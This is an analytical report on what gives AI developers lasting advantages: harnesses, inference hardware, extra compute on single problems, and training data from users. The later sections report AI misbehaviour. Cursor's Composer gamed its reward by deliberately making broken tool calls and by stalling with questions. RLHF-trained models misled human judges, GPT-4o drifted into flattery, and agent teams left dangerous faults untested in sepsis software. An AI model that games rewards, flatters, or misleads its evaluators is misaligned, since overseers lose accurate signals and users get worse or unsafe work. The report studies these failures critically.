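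Adapting a harness to a model also takes fairly little work. *Reinforcement Building* (2026) describes an automatic method for security tasks that needs only a few hundred practice attempts per model. A harness built for one model lowered another's score by 12.2 points, which confirms that a mismatch can hurt performance, but each model gained most from the harness built for it. A trailing developer whose model does badly in popular harnesses can build a better one, or train the model on records from several of them. In tests, at least, a good harness seems to give a modest advantage that rivals can soon match.

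### What the tests leave out

These tests remove much of what a business needs from a harness. Arjmandi switched off the commercial products' own approval and security controls so that every agent faced the same limits. Liu and Han cut off network access after finding that 71% of the DeepSeek and Qwen attempts had looked up the published fix. Those choices are sensible for comparing programming ability fairly, but a company needs a harness to control which files an agent may change and when it must ask a person for approval.

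Agent software also has to connect to other systems. Gorinova and colleagues at the software company Tessl distinguish the harness that handles one task from a wider "system harness". The wider system turns a goal into tasks, assigns them to agents and sends the results to reviewers. It can also use information that arrives days or weeks later, such as a customer complaint or a decision to undo a change, whereas most benchmarks stop when the agent submits its work.

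Benchmarks also omit memory between jobs. Some harnesses save procedures that worked before and facts about the user, but an agent that starts each test task afresh has little chance to benefit from them. After six months in one company, an agent with this memory might know which software tests are unreliable and who has to approve a change to the payroll system.

These features directly affect real-world power. An agent with permission to change a bank's live systems can do more good or harm than a cleverer one that can only suggest changes to an employee. A follower can write its own software for permissions, connections and memory, as it can for any other part of a harness, but it cannot copy the access that the bank's security staff have approved for a rival's agent or what that agent has learned there. If harnesses give any developer a lasting advantage, it will probably come more from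 customers' dependence on an installed tool and the data that passes through it than from the code.

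## How many copies each developer can run

A follower can match the leader's model and agent software and still have far fewer machines to run them on, because chips, buildings and power supplies are much harder to copy than code. A rough way to compare developers' hardware is to estimate how many human workers it would take to do as much in a day as all the copies of a developer's model, on tasks the model can do.

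### From chips to workers

The calculation has two steps:

tokens per day = operations per day ÷ operations per token

workers = tokens per day ÷ tokens per human workday

An operation is one addition or multiplication on a chip, and only the operations available for inference count.

In October 2025, Epoch AI did this calculation for OpenAI, whose main model was then GPT-5. The numbers are out of date, but the steps work for any developer. Epoch estimated that OpenAI's inference hardware had the capacity of about 480,000 Nvidia H100 chips. At full speed, an H100 performs nearly 2 × 10^15 operations a second, so 480,000 of them would perform about 8 × 10^25 a day. Chips spend much of their time waiting for data, so Epoch assumed that they reach only 5% to 30% of full speed. That left about 10^25 operations a day.

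GPT-5 probably needs 100 to 600 billion operations per token, two for each parameter it uses, so OpenAI could produce between 10 and 100 trillion tokens a day. Epoch also made an estimate from usage, when ChatGPT was sending about 4 billion messages a day. If the average message took 4,000 tokens and other companies' software added another quarter, the total was 20 trillion tokens a day. Combining the two methods gave a median estimate of about 19 trillion.

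Converting tokens into workers is the weakest step, because a model may need more tokens than a person to do the same work. People think at about 380 words a minute, or roughly 240,000 tokens in an eight-hour day. At that rate, OpenAI's output of 19 trillion tokens a day would equal the thinking of 80 million people. But on METR's software tasks, GPT-5 typically used 100,000 to 1 million tokens to do what takes a person an hour. That is 0.8 to 8 million tokens per workday, so OpenAI's daily output would equal the work of 2.4 to 24 million people.

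Epoch's combined estimate had a median of 7 million workers, more than three times the staff of the world's largest employer. The 90% interval ran from 400,000 to around 300 million. Dividing OpenAI's computing power by a common estimate of the human brain's gives about 100,000, which is below that range.

### A follower with a tenth of the hardware

Suppose a follower has a model exactly like GPT-5 but only 48,000 H100-equivalents for inference. It can produce 1.9 trillion tokens a day, enough for 700,000 workers, compared with the leader's 7 million. If its model also uses twice as many operations per token, its output falls to 0.95 trillion tokens a day and its workforce to 350,000, one-twentieth of the leader's, even though the two developers have the same benchmark score.

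That ratio is much more certain than either headcount because the number of tokens a human workday is worth, which nobody knows, appears in both calculations and cancels out. If both developers keep their chips equally busy, the ratio depends only on how much hardware each has, how many operations each needs per token, and how many tokens each needs per task. Here the leader has 10 times as much hardware, and the follower needs twice as many operations per token and the same number of tokens per task, so the ratio is 20. The difference in tokens per task can be large, since a model that reasons at length or runs in a wasteful harness uses more tokens for the same job.

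A follower's model can also take less computation to run. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 scored about as well on Epoch's index in 2026 as GPT-5 had in August 2025. Kimi uses 32 billion parameters for each token, while Epoch guesses that GPT-5 uses 50 to 300 billion. If so, Kimi needs between a tenth and two thirds as many operations per token, which could make up for much of a tenfold shortage of chips. But Kimi K2.6 came out months after GPT-5, and developers had learned to get more from small models by then. OpenAI could use similar improvements, and it also had a stronger model by that time.

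### Memory and long contexts

Counting operations overstates what chips can do when a model has to keep track of a lot of text, as agents usually do. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimates the effect for a scenario in which all the world's GB200 and GB300 chips, Nvidia's best at the end of 2025, run Kimi K2.6. These 3.4 million chips provided about 40% of the world's AI computing power.

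A model handles a request in two stages. First it reads the whole input at once and stores intermediate results for every token in the KV cache. Then it writes its answer one token at a time. For each new token, the chips must fetch the model's weights, 500 gigabytes in this case, and the request's cache from memory. A rack of 72 chips can fetch 576 terabytes a second, so fetching the weights alone takes almost a thousandth of a second, and the processors are idle for much of this stage.

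Serving many users together increases total output, because the chips can fetch the weights once and use them for everyone's next token. By Epoch's formulas, a rack of GB200s could in theory produce about 109,000 tokens a second with 100 users and about 667,000 with 870. Beyond 870 users, the processors are fully busy, and adding users only slows everyone down.

This saving does not apply to the caches, because each user has a different one. A cache takes up about 280 megabytes with 8,000 tokens of input and about 4.5 gigabytes with 128,000, and the chips have to fetch the whole cache again for every token they write. Reading the longer input also takes more computation, because there are sixteen times as many tokens and the work of comparing each one with all the earlier ones grows with the square of the length.

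Epoch adjusted its model to match tests on real machines and then estimated the total output for requests that each produce 1,000 tokens:

| Input per request | Tokens written per second, all GB200 and GB300 chips |
|---|---|
| 8,000 tokens | 20 billion |
| 25,000 tokens, typical of a programming agent | 6 billion |
| 128,000 tokens | 500 million |

Making the input 16 times as long cuts output by a factor of 40. If a model needs 0.8 to 8 million tokens to do a human workday's work, as on METR's tasks, 500 million tokens a second is equivalent to the work of only 5 to 54 million people.

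The bottom row probably underestimates how many agents each developer can run. Epoch treated every request as new, but most of what an agent sends to the model is text the model has already processed. SemiAnalysis' *InferenceX Research* describes the reuse as nearly total, so chips that have kept the earlier results in a cache can skip most of the input processing. The cache takes up memory, though, and SemiAnalysis finds that in long conversations operators have to move part of it to slower storage.

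H100-equivalents measure operations, so two developers with the same number of them can run different numbers of agents if one has faster memory. *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li, 2026) therefore proposes an index that also covers memory and the links between chips. *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, also by Li, uses that index and finds that the world's capacity for running agents grew much faster than its raw computing power, which grew 2.6-fold. Newer chips seem to be especially good at running agents, so a follower that has to use older ones may be further behind than its total in H100-equivalents suggests.

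### Who has the hardware

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) has the best estimates for individual developers, as of the end of 2025. The estimates include chips used for research and training as well as inference.

| Developer | H100-equivalents, end of 2025 | 90% interval | Newer information, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | Forecasts of 5–6 gigawatts by year-end, up from 1.9 |
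| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | Large new chip deliveries, DeepMind's share unknown |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | Forecasts of 5–6 gigawatts by year-end, up from 1.4 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | No new estimate |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million | About 0.3 million rented to Anthropic; expansion under way |

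OpenAI split its computing power about evenly in 2025 between inference and research (including training). That implies about 870,000 H100-equivalents for inference by December, nearly twice the number in Epoch's October calculation. On the same assumptions, OpenAI's 7 million workers would have grown to about 13 million. Anthropic spent most of its computing budget that year on research and training. On the central estimates, that leaves it fewer than 600,000 H100-equivalents for inference, less than 70% of OpenAI's number.

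The estimate for OpenAI is better supported than the one for Anthropic. OpenAI disclosed how much electricity its data centers can draw, and Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) explains how Epoch converted that into chips. A separate calculation from OpenAI's spending gave almost the same answer. The figure for Anthropic rests mainly on a memo from OpenAI to its investors. According to Quartz (2026), OpenAI argued in the memo that it had a structural lead in infrastructure, so it had a reason to understate Anthropic's capacity. Other evidence is mixed. Anthropic's reported spending on computing in 2025 was only 42% of OpenAI's, but Anthropic has since said it uses over a million of Amazon's Trainium2 chips, worth about 660,000 H100-equivalents, in addition to its Google and Nvidia chips.

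The share of chips that Google and Meta give their AI laboratories is hard to estimate. Google owned about 5 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, far more than OpenAI used. But about half of its AI computing power goes to its cloud business, and advertising and search need some of the rest. Epoch guesses that DeepMind had a little under half of Google's chips in operation. Meta uses roughly half of its chips to choose the posts and advertisements that people see.

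The order at the top may have changed by now. Josh You, in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, estimates Anthropic's computing spending at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or close to $40 billion a year. OpenAI planned to spend about $50 billion in 2026. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) cites forecasts of 5 to 6 gigawatts for each company, and Parekh (2026), in *AI: Anthropic's Mega Data Center Sprint*, also gives a figure of 5 gigawatts for Anthropic. Even if its chips were only as efficient as in 2025, 5 gigawatts would give Anthropic more than 4 million H100-equivalents. Google has also been adding chips quickly. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPU chips, shipped 2 million H100-equivalents of them in the third quarter, though some of Google's capacity goes to customers such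 as Anthropic.

There are no comparable estimates for DeepSeek, Moonshot or the other Chinese developers. Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026) covers only the five American developers, which Epoch believes have the most computing power. Bogaart and colleagues estimate national shares of about 10% for China and 72% for the United States, which gives some idea of the gap. Chip makers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents worldwide by the end of 2025. If China had a tenth of those, all its companies together had about 2 million, little more than OpenAI alone was using.

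China's real capacity could be higher. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* leaves smuggled chips out of its estimates, and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, mentions trade data suggesting that $3 billion worth reached China through Malaysia. Chinese companies can also rent machines abroad, and *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) notes that a supercomputer's location does not show who uses it.

### Total computing power as the American advantage

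In RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025), Lennart Heim expected China to match American models that year but argued that this would matter less than most people assumed. Even a large American company uses only a fraction of its computing power to train its best model, so a country with much less can still build a competitive one. Heim compared such a country to a manufacturer with few production lines, which can make a flagship product but not in large numbers. A shortage of chips limits how many companies can work at the frontier, how many ideas they can test and how many copies of their models they can run.

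Heim then treats AI systems as employees. He wrote that the United States had roughly ten times China's computing power, so it could deploy ten times as many of them in areas from drug discovery to logistics. His figure was high, since the chart in the same article shows the United States with 77% of the world's computing power and China with 12%, a ratio of about 6.4. The newer shares give a ratio of about 7. If the models are equally good and need the same computing power to run, a country with seven times the hardware can run about seven times as many copies. Moonshot halted new subscriptions after it unveiled Kimi K3, which is the kind of problem we would expect from Heim's argument.

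How much more power a developer gets from seven times the copies depends first on what the copies can do. Extra copies of a model that fails at a task will not get it done, and none of the models in Epoch's November trial met its standard for employees. If two developers have equal models, this limits both. It can also shrink the larger developer's advantage, because people with few copies will give them the most valuable work, while people with many will also use them for less valuable work. In *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, Li and Bye (2026) ask whether there will be enough work for all the agents. They estimate that the chips made over two years could run tens to hundreds of millions of agents on today's best models. If the useful work ran out at 50 million agents, a country that could run 350 million would have little advantage over one that could run 50 million.

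Much of the American hardware is also used for other things or controlled by someone else. Epoch AI estimates that the five leading developers together used less than half of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. It found that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world total, and these companies rent a large part of their share to customers, who may be foreign. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use. Microsoft runs OpenAI's models on some of its own machines for its own customers, and OpenAI probably cannot switch those machines to research. In 2026 SpaceXAI agreed to rent its entire Colossus 1 data center to Anthropic, so hardware that counted toward SpaceXAI's total now runs Anthropic's models.

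Even the copies a developer runs itself mostly do what customers ask. The 19 trillion tokens a day in Epoch's calculation were largely answers to ChatGPT users. OpenAI could use those machines for a project of its own, but it would have to cut off the people paying for them. The worker count is therefore better evidence of the power a developer could use than of the power it is already using. The same is true of a country. The American total includes machines that recommend videos, and the government would need contracts or emergency powers to use them for anything else.

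Some capacity sits idle. Heim told Scientific American in 2026 (*What is the AI compute crunch*) that developers try to build exactly as much capacity as they need but cannot forecast the amount, and that a company that builds too much has wasted enormous sums. Demand also rises and falls with the hours people are awake. Idle chips don't help developers' sales, but developers can use them for research while customers are asleep.

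In 2026, however, the usual problem was too little capacity. Some of Anthropic's heaviest users complained in March that they were reaching five-hour usage limits in 20 minutes. *AI's compute wars* (Axios, 2026) reported in April that the largest technology companies would invest nearly $700 billion during the year and still not meet demand. Epoch found signs that demand for tokens was growing about tenfold a year and the capacity to produce them 3.4-fold, although it could not tell how much of the demand was for large models. Chip rental prices rose about 30%. *OpenAI and Anthropic scramble for smaller data centers* (Uko, 2026) reported that by September both companies were looking for sites of 20 to 30 megawatts because their giant projects would not be ready soon enough.

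Heim's argument is strongest in a shortage like this, because customers want the work that every extra chip can do. A developer with the best model can lose business for lack of machines. Claude had the highest score on Epoch's index, but in a November survey by the research firm Futurum, which Nick Patience reported, 62% of companies using Claude said that usage limits or capacity had slowed or blocked their work in the previous 30 days. The figure was 37% for ChatGPT and 32% for Gemini. Claude's customers may use it more heavily, so the survey is only a rough guide to which developers are short of chips. If companies eventually build more computing capacity than they can sell, the same difference in hardware will matter less.

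Computing power is useful even to a developer whose models fall behind. Heim thinks OpenAI would still have a great deal of power if it stopped making good models tomorrow, and SpaceXAI's deal with Anthropic, worth up to $15 billion a year, suggests how much such a company could earn by renting out its computing power. A developer that keeps its hardware for itself can use it for research without waiting for customers to find work for it. Seven million workers would be a small addition to the world's workforce, but Epoch estimates that the leading AI laboratories employ only about 10,000 people in total. If the copies could do the research, one percent of the seven million would outnumber those employees seven to one.

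## What extra computing buys on a single problem

A developer with ten times a rival's inference compute can run ten times as many jobs or use more compute on one job. The same model often does better with more compute, so two developers with identical models can get different results on the same problem. The developer can use the extra compute to have the model reason longer, writing out and checking more intermediate steps before it answers. It can also run many separate attempts, or a team of agents that divides the work.

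### Repeated attempts

Separate attempts are the easiest case to calculate. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

If each attempt has a *p* = 2% chance of success, at least one of ten attempts succeeds about 18% of the time, and at least one of a hundred succeeds about 87% of the time. A leader with enough computing for a hundred attempts will therefore usually solve a problem that a follower limited to ten attempts with the same model will usually fail to solve. The difference mostly disappears on easier problems, since ten attempts are already enough 99.9% of the time when *p* = 50%. On a very hard problem, with *p* = 0.01%, even a hundred attempts are enough only about 1% of the time, so neither developer is likely to solve it.

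The formula assumes the attempts are independent, but copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose 2% is an average over many problems, half of which the model can never solve and half of which it has a 4% chance of solving on each attempt. A hundred attempts at each problem would then solve about 98% of the solvable half, or 49% of the total. If the model always solved the same 2% of problems and no others, a hundred attempts would be no better than one.

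Somebody also has to recognize a right answer. If each attempt has a 2% chance of being right, a hundred attempts produce two right answers on average, and picking one at random is still right only 2% of the time. Choosing the most common answer doesn't help if many of the copies make the same mistake. An imperfect check helps up to a point. If it accepts every right answer and 5% of the wrong ones, an accepted answer has a 29% chance of being right, however many attempts the developer runs. Programmers can test code, and mathematicians can write a proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, but there is no comparable check for a business strategy.

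Answers to many problems are better or worse rather than right or wrong. *When Agents Slow Down* (Liu, Mang and colleagues, 2026) calculates the value of independent attempts at such problems. If two developers use the same model and make *n* and *m* attempts, every attempt is equally likely to be the best, so the first developer has the best answer with probability *n*/(*n* + *m*). With ten times as many attempts, it wins ten times out of eleven, though perhaps by a tiny margin.

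### Measured gains

Testers usually publish scores for a fixed token budget, from 16,000 tokens per task on one medical benchmark to as many as 16 million on a programming one. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) tested six OpenAI and Anthropic models with much larger budgets. Each model made ten runs at every task. It could submit multiple answers in each run, and the run counted as a success if any answer was right. In half the runs, the software told the model whether each answer was correct.

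| Benchmark | Usual budget, tokens | Budget tested | Average gain, points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench (command-line work) | 0.9–7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (programming) | 0.5–16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

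For the two benchmarks with a range of usual budgets, the gain is measured from the top of that range, which partly explains why it is so small. The gains on the first two benchmarks also varied a lot from model to model, and the FrontierMath figure comes from only 12 problems.

The budget at which models stopped improving varied widely by benchmark. All six models stopped improving within the usual 16,000 tokens on HealthBench, but were still improving at 10 million on TerminalBench. McFadyen and colleagues also report that all ten models tested on 71 hacking puzzles were still improving at 50 million tokens. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) reports that larger budgets raised success on a set of hacking puzzles, but that runs that used more computing did not necessarily score higher in a test of investigating attacks.

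Newer models generally made better use of large computing budgets. On FrontierMath, Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5 leveled off early, while their successors mostly kept improving. A score at the usual budget may therefore increasingly understate what a developer with plenty of computing power can do with its best model. Two models that tie at the usual budget could also be far apart at ten times that budget.

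These gains depend on the two conditions for repeated attempts. When McFadyen and colleagues counted only a model's first or last answer in the runs without feedback, success rates fell on most benchmarks. The largest drop was on HealthBench, where models often replaced a good answer with a worse one. On Humanity's Last Exam, resubmitting added 25 points when the models learned whether each answer was right, but only 9 when they did not. On SWE-Bench Pro, 31% of the runs with feedback ended because the model kept submitting essentially the same wrong answer, and only 0.3% because it ran out of tokens.

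The best way to divide a token budget depends on the task. Splitting the same number of tokens among ten shorter runs instead of using them all in one long run raised success from 42% to 61% on Humanity's Last Exam, but only from 67% to 70% on SWE-Bench Pro, where each run needs many steps to make progress. In *Interaction Scaling* (2026), a small experiment with Claude Sonnet 4 on 15 hard programming tasks, feedback helped more than longer reasoning or more attempts. With 5,000 tokens per task, longer reasoning alone solved 73% of the tasks and separate attempts solved 78%. A single agent that received feedback and revised its code solved 93%.

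Very long runs eventually use computing less efficiently than several shorter, independent ones. Liu and colleagues gave four commercial agents up to 100 million tokens for each of 14 open-ended problems, such as making a program run faster. The agents kept finding better solutions, and at first several improved faster than they would have through independent attempts, but by the end all four were improving more slowly than they would have that way. On a puzzle about packing shapes, the ratings for Moonshot's Kimi K2.7 imply that three runs of about 33 million tokens would beat a single run of 100 million about 82% of the time, and ten runs of 10 million would beat it about 89% of the time.

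One likely reason is that an agent chooses an approach early and then only refines it. *What is Missing from AI Post-Training AI* (2026) describes this pattern in agents training other models. On the hardest of its three tests, using about 14 million more tokens raised the score by one problem, which could have been chance. Human experts seem better at switching approaches. On one programming contest problem, agents running GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8 leveled off during runs of up to three days, while the ten best human contestants kept improving and eventually overtook them. That comparison covers only one problem and two models that their makers have since replaced, so the limit may already have changed.

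### The Navier–Stokes result

In September 2026, OpenAI put far more computing into one problem about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. A $1 million Millennium Prize Problem concerns whether a flow that starts smooth can break down, with speeds that grow without limit in a finite time. OpenAI's agents proved that it can when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid.

According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), the group that found the proof had about 10,000 agents working at once and finished about 88 hours after the first agents started. Work on the problem took 2.7 million messages between agents and about 130 billion output tokens. GPT-6 Astra then spent 17 hours putting the proof into Lean. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI estimated that the computing cost several million dollars, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One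 of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*.

Mathematics suits this approach because Lean can confirm a right answer. OpenAI also varied the attempts by having some groups of agents try to prove that flows always stay smooth, having others try to prove the opposite, and encouraging different methods. Nearly 100 agents had solved a related problem about the Euler equations, which leave out friction, in about 50 hours. The researchers then moved agents from the other prize problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them the Euler solution. The researchers also steered the work by later passing useful ideas between groups, and they switched to a further-trained version of the model partway through.

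The result shows that a developer can direct thousands of agents at one question for a few days and get an answer that mathematicians had failed to find for decades. Whether the job needed 10,000 agents is unclear, because OpenAI reports no comparison run with 1,000 copies of the same model. The model was new and significantly more capable than GPT-6 Astra, so its capability, rather than the number of copies, may explain much of the success. The agents also had a good starting point, because Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had already developed a method for producing breakdowns, although it needed an irregular outside force.

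In November, Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic released a stronger result, obtained by another route, proving that a flow can break down with no outside force. *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Tao, 2026) describes their strategy, which was to build an approximate solution numerically and then prove that it leads to an exact one. They used AI heavily and published ten weeks after OpenAI, so their success does not show that computing power was unimportant. But it does make it harder to argue that only a company able to run 10,000 agents could have solved the problem. Credit for the September result is disputed. Buckmaster has questioned whether the pair's unpublished work in OpenAI's tools reached its model, while OpenAI says its researchers and agents did not see that work before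 its release.

The effort also used little of OpenAI's total capacity, averaging about 35 billion output tokens a day, or 0.2% of the 19 trillion that Epoch AI estimated OpenAI could produce daily in late 2025. Its share of OpenAI's computing power was probably higher, because a stronger model likely needs more operations per token and the agents also had to process a lot of input. Even so, a follower with a tenth of OpenAI's hardware could probably have done the same run if it had the model. The leader's extra hardware would help most with working on many such problems at once.

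### The limits of large teams

A team can work on several parts of a job at the same time, but some steps have to wait for others. Computer engineers use a formula called Amdahl's law to calculate the effect. If a share *s* of the work must run in order and *n* agents can split the rest perfectly, the team finishes

1 / (*s* + (1 − *s*)/*n*)

times as fast as one agent. With *s* = 10%, ten agents are 5.3 times as fast as one, and a hundred are 9.2 times as fast. A developer with ten times as many agents as its rival would therefore finish only about 1.7 times as fast, and no number of agents could make the job go more than ten times as fast. In the Navier–Stokes project, more agents searching for a proof would not have shortened the 17 hours of work in Lean that followed.

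Agents can also duplicate each other's work. If a hundred agents each choose at random among a hundred equally promising approaches, they will try only about 63 of them. Copies of one model probably tend to choose the same approaches, so they would try fewer. Agents can prevent this by communicating, but the number of possible conversations grows much faster than the team, from 45 pairs among ten agents to about 50 million among 10,000. Every message an agent reads also uses computing power and space in its context window. Agents that share ideas too early may all settle on the same wrong one and lose the benefit of independent attempts. OpenAI's method of letting groups work separately and combining their ideas later is a compromise between duplicated work and the problems of communication.

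In a team, each agent may also leave it to the others to check that the whole thing works. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams of one manager and eight programmers, all running the same Claude model. One task was to write software that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The instructions were to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost below $1,000 per patient, but it was impossible to do both. With Claude Mythos Preview, the share of cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the teams' software than for the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points with Opus 4.6 and 1 point with Sonnet 4.6.

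Agents in the teams were less likely to test the finished software on patient records or to fix a dangerous fault when they found one. These differences accounted for most of the gap. Better models did not reliably solve the problem. On a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had a gap of 3 points, and the other four models had gaps of 12 to 17. Diffusion of responsibility explained the results less clearly on this task.

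The experiment measured how teams traded safety against cost, so it does not show that teams are worse at finding a proof or finishing a program. But any large project can fail if nobody tests the whole, even if every part passes its own test. Srinivasan and colleagues found that a group chat and reviews of each other's work did not reliably help. The most dependable remedy was to make one agent responsible for the whole system's safety, with authority to change any part, and to have the manager write a shared safety document. A follower can organize its agents this way without buying more chips.

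## Data from people using the model

People who use a model generate deployment data, including records of the answers they rejected, the corrections they typed and sometimes whether the result worked. A developer can train on this data, and a better model may attract more users, who produce more data. If this cycle is strong, two developers with equal scores today will diverge unless their models get similar amounts of use. A follower can buy or generate other training data and lose little if the cycle is weak.

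### From a session to a new model

Suppose a programmer asks an agent to fix a bug. The agent edits three files, and the programmer undoes one of the edits and complains about it. The product logs all of this. The AI developer's software then counts the two surviving edits as successes and the undone one as a failure. Training makes the model more likely to act as it did in the successes. The developer runs the updated model through a fixed set of tests, perhaps tries it on a fraction of users, and releases it if nothing important has got worse.

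Many users never rate a reply, so developers also look for signs of its quality in how users behave. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026) describes small models that learn to predict from a conversation whether the user will do something that suggests what they think of a reply, such as ask for a different one. A developer can use those predictions to score replies that no user has seen.

A written complaint from a user holds more information than a click. In *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026), the model processes its old answer again along with the user's next message. Training then raises the probability of words that look better in hindsight and lowers that of words that look worse. Training this way on raw conversations from WildChat, a public collection, improved instruction-following on standard tests without human labels.

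Feedback can also guide training without becoming training data. Robinson explains in *Recursive Model Improvement* (2026) that Cursor, which makes a programming tool, sorts its users' complaints by type of weakness. It then writes tests and practice tasks aimed at those weaknesses, so the model may never train on the original sessions.

### Cursor's five-hour cycle

Cursor's *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes in unusual detail how the company retrains Composer, its own programming model, on live use. Each cycle starts with billions of tokens from users' sessions with the current version. Cursor converts the users' responses into rewards, adjusts all the model's weights, checks the result on a set of tests and releases it. The process takes about five hours, so Cursor can release several versions a day. The speed helps because training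 is harder, and more likely to overshoot, when the sessions come from an older version than the one in training.

Cursor compared versions of Composer 1.5 by giving them to different users:

| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| Agent's edit stays in the code | +2.28% |
| User sends a dissatisfied follow-up | −3.13% |
| Waiting time | −10.3% |

The company is reporting on its own product, and it gives no margin of error, number of users, or figure for how often edits survived before the change. The comparison also leaves out the alternative that matters most to a follower, which is using the same computing power for more simulated practice.

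The cycle also rewarded some bad habits. Cursor at first threw out any session in which Composer made an invalid request to a tool, such as a malformed command. Composer learned to make broken requests deliberately on tasks it was likely to fail, because those failures then didn't count against it. Cursor fixed this by counting broken requests as failures. Part of the reward also depended on the quality of Composer's edits, and it began asking clarifying questions to put off risky ones. Cursor changed the reward to fix this; otherwise, the rate of editing would have fallen steeply.

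Jackson and colleagues argue that cheating is harder to get away with in live use than in simulation, because real users notice when they don't get what they want. That is convincing when an agent keeps asking questions instead of working, but less so when it leaves a security hole that the user won't find for a year.

### What real sessions contain

Public text is full of finished work. A public software project, for example, shows the accepted code but usually little of the vague request behind it or the failed attempts along the way. AI developers can fill some of this gap with simulated workspaces, but as Jackson and colleagues point out, a computer is much easier to simulate than the person using it.

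*Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), by Cursor's research team, measures part of the difference by comparing public tests with CursorBench, a set of real tasks from Cursor's own engineers. The median CursorBench task requires changes to 181 lines of code, compared with 7 to 10 in two widely used public tests. Its description is 390 characters long, compared with 1,185 to 3,055 in the public tests. In one example, an engineer reports in a couple of lines that a job fails even though its retries succeed. The agent has to search the company's live logs, ignore unrelated warnings and trace the fault to a bug in another program that had converted the code.

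Knowing what users ask for seems to help a lot in building practice tasks. Cursor made Composer 2 by training Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K2.5 further on code and then on simulated Cursor sessions. This training raised the model's CursorBench score from 36.0% to 61.3%, close to GPT-5.4's 63.9%. On a public test of bug fixing in several programming languages, Composer 2 scored 73.7%, compared with Kimi's 65.1% in Cursor's harness and 73.0% as reported by Moonshot. The larger gain on CursorBench could mean that Composer 2 became better at real work in general, or only at the kind of work Cursor's engineers do. Most of the training was simulated, so these figures don't isolate the value of live data.

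A company that owns a coding product sees more of a session than one that only supplies the model. The owner of the editor can see whether the programmer deleted the code the next morning, and the supplier can't. The supplier does see the history of the job, including error messages, because a harness resends it with every call. A blog essay, *$60 Billion for a Data Flywheel, $10 Million for a Working Memory*, therefore overstates the gap when it argues that a company like DeepSeek, which mainly supplies models for other firms' tools, sees only isolated requests and answers.

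### What spoils the data

Most signals from users are ambiguous. Someone may delete an edit because it was wrong, or because the plan changed. *Different Feedback, Different Updates* (2026) notes that one message from a user can imply several changes that apply in different circumstances, or give no reliable reason to change anything. Because of this ambiguity, Cursor needs large batches of sessions to make progress, which puts products with few users at a disadvantage.

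Users also approve wrong answers, and training on their approval can make this worse. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Wen and colleagues trained models on human approval and then gave people a few minutes to judge the answers. The training did not make the models more accurate, but people accepted wrong answers about 24 percentage points more often on reading questions and 18 points more often on programming tasks.

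Users also approve of flattery. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days because the model had become excessively agreeable. The company later explained that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that this had weakened the signal keeping flattery in check. A developer with hundreds of times as many ratings would have had the same problem, because more data reduces random error but not consistent bias.

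Privacy terms can exclude the best sessions from the data. The same blog essay describes rules that Atlassian, which makes project management software, introduced in August 2026. All customers except those on the most expensive plan have to share some data about how they use the products. So large organizations, whose work is probably the hardest to find in public text, are best able to withhold their data. Some of Anthropic's business customers had agreements that it would retain none of their data, according to Axios' *SpaceXAI wipes customer data after Grok uploads sensitive information* (2026). Anthropic nevertheless began keeping data from its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for 30 days, for safety work.

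Collecting too much data is also risky. Axios describes a test in which SpaceXAI's programming tool uploaded 5.1 gigabytes for a task that needed 192 kilobytes. SpaceXAI then deleted customer data, and it remained unclear how many users the problem had affected.

### When more data stops helping

The value of extra data depends on what the developer wants to learn from it. Suppose a developer wants to know which of two versions of a model users prefer, measured by the share of edits they keep, which is about half. To have a good chance of detecting a difference of 2 percentage points, it needs around 10,000 sessions with each version. Detecting a difference of 0.2 points takes around a million. A hundred times as much use therefore lets a developer find improvements a tenth the size. These are diminishing returns, and a follower with a modest product can still find the large improvements.

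Data from use keeps its value longest for unusual work, because rare failures take many sessions to observe. If a fault appears once in 100,000 sessions, a developer with 10 million sessions a day sees it about 100 times a day, and one with 100,000 sessions a day sees it about once. The second developer needs more than three months to collect the examples that the first gets in a day. By then the first may have fixed the fault and moved on to others.

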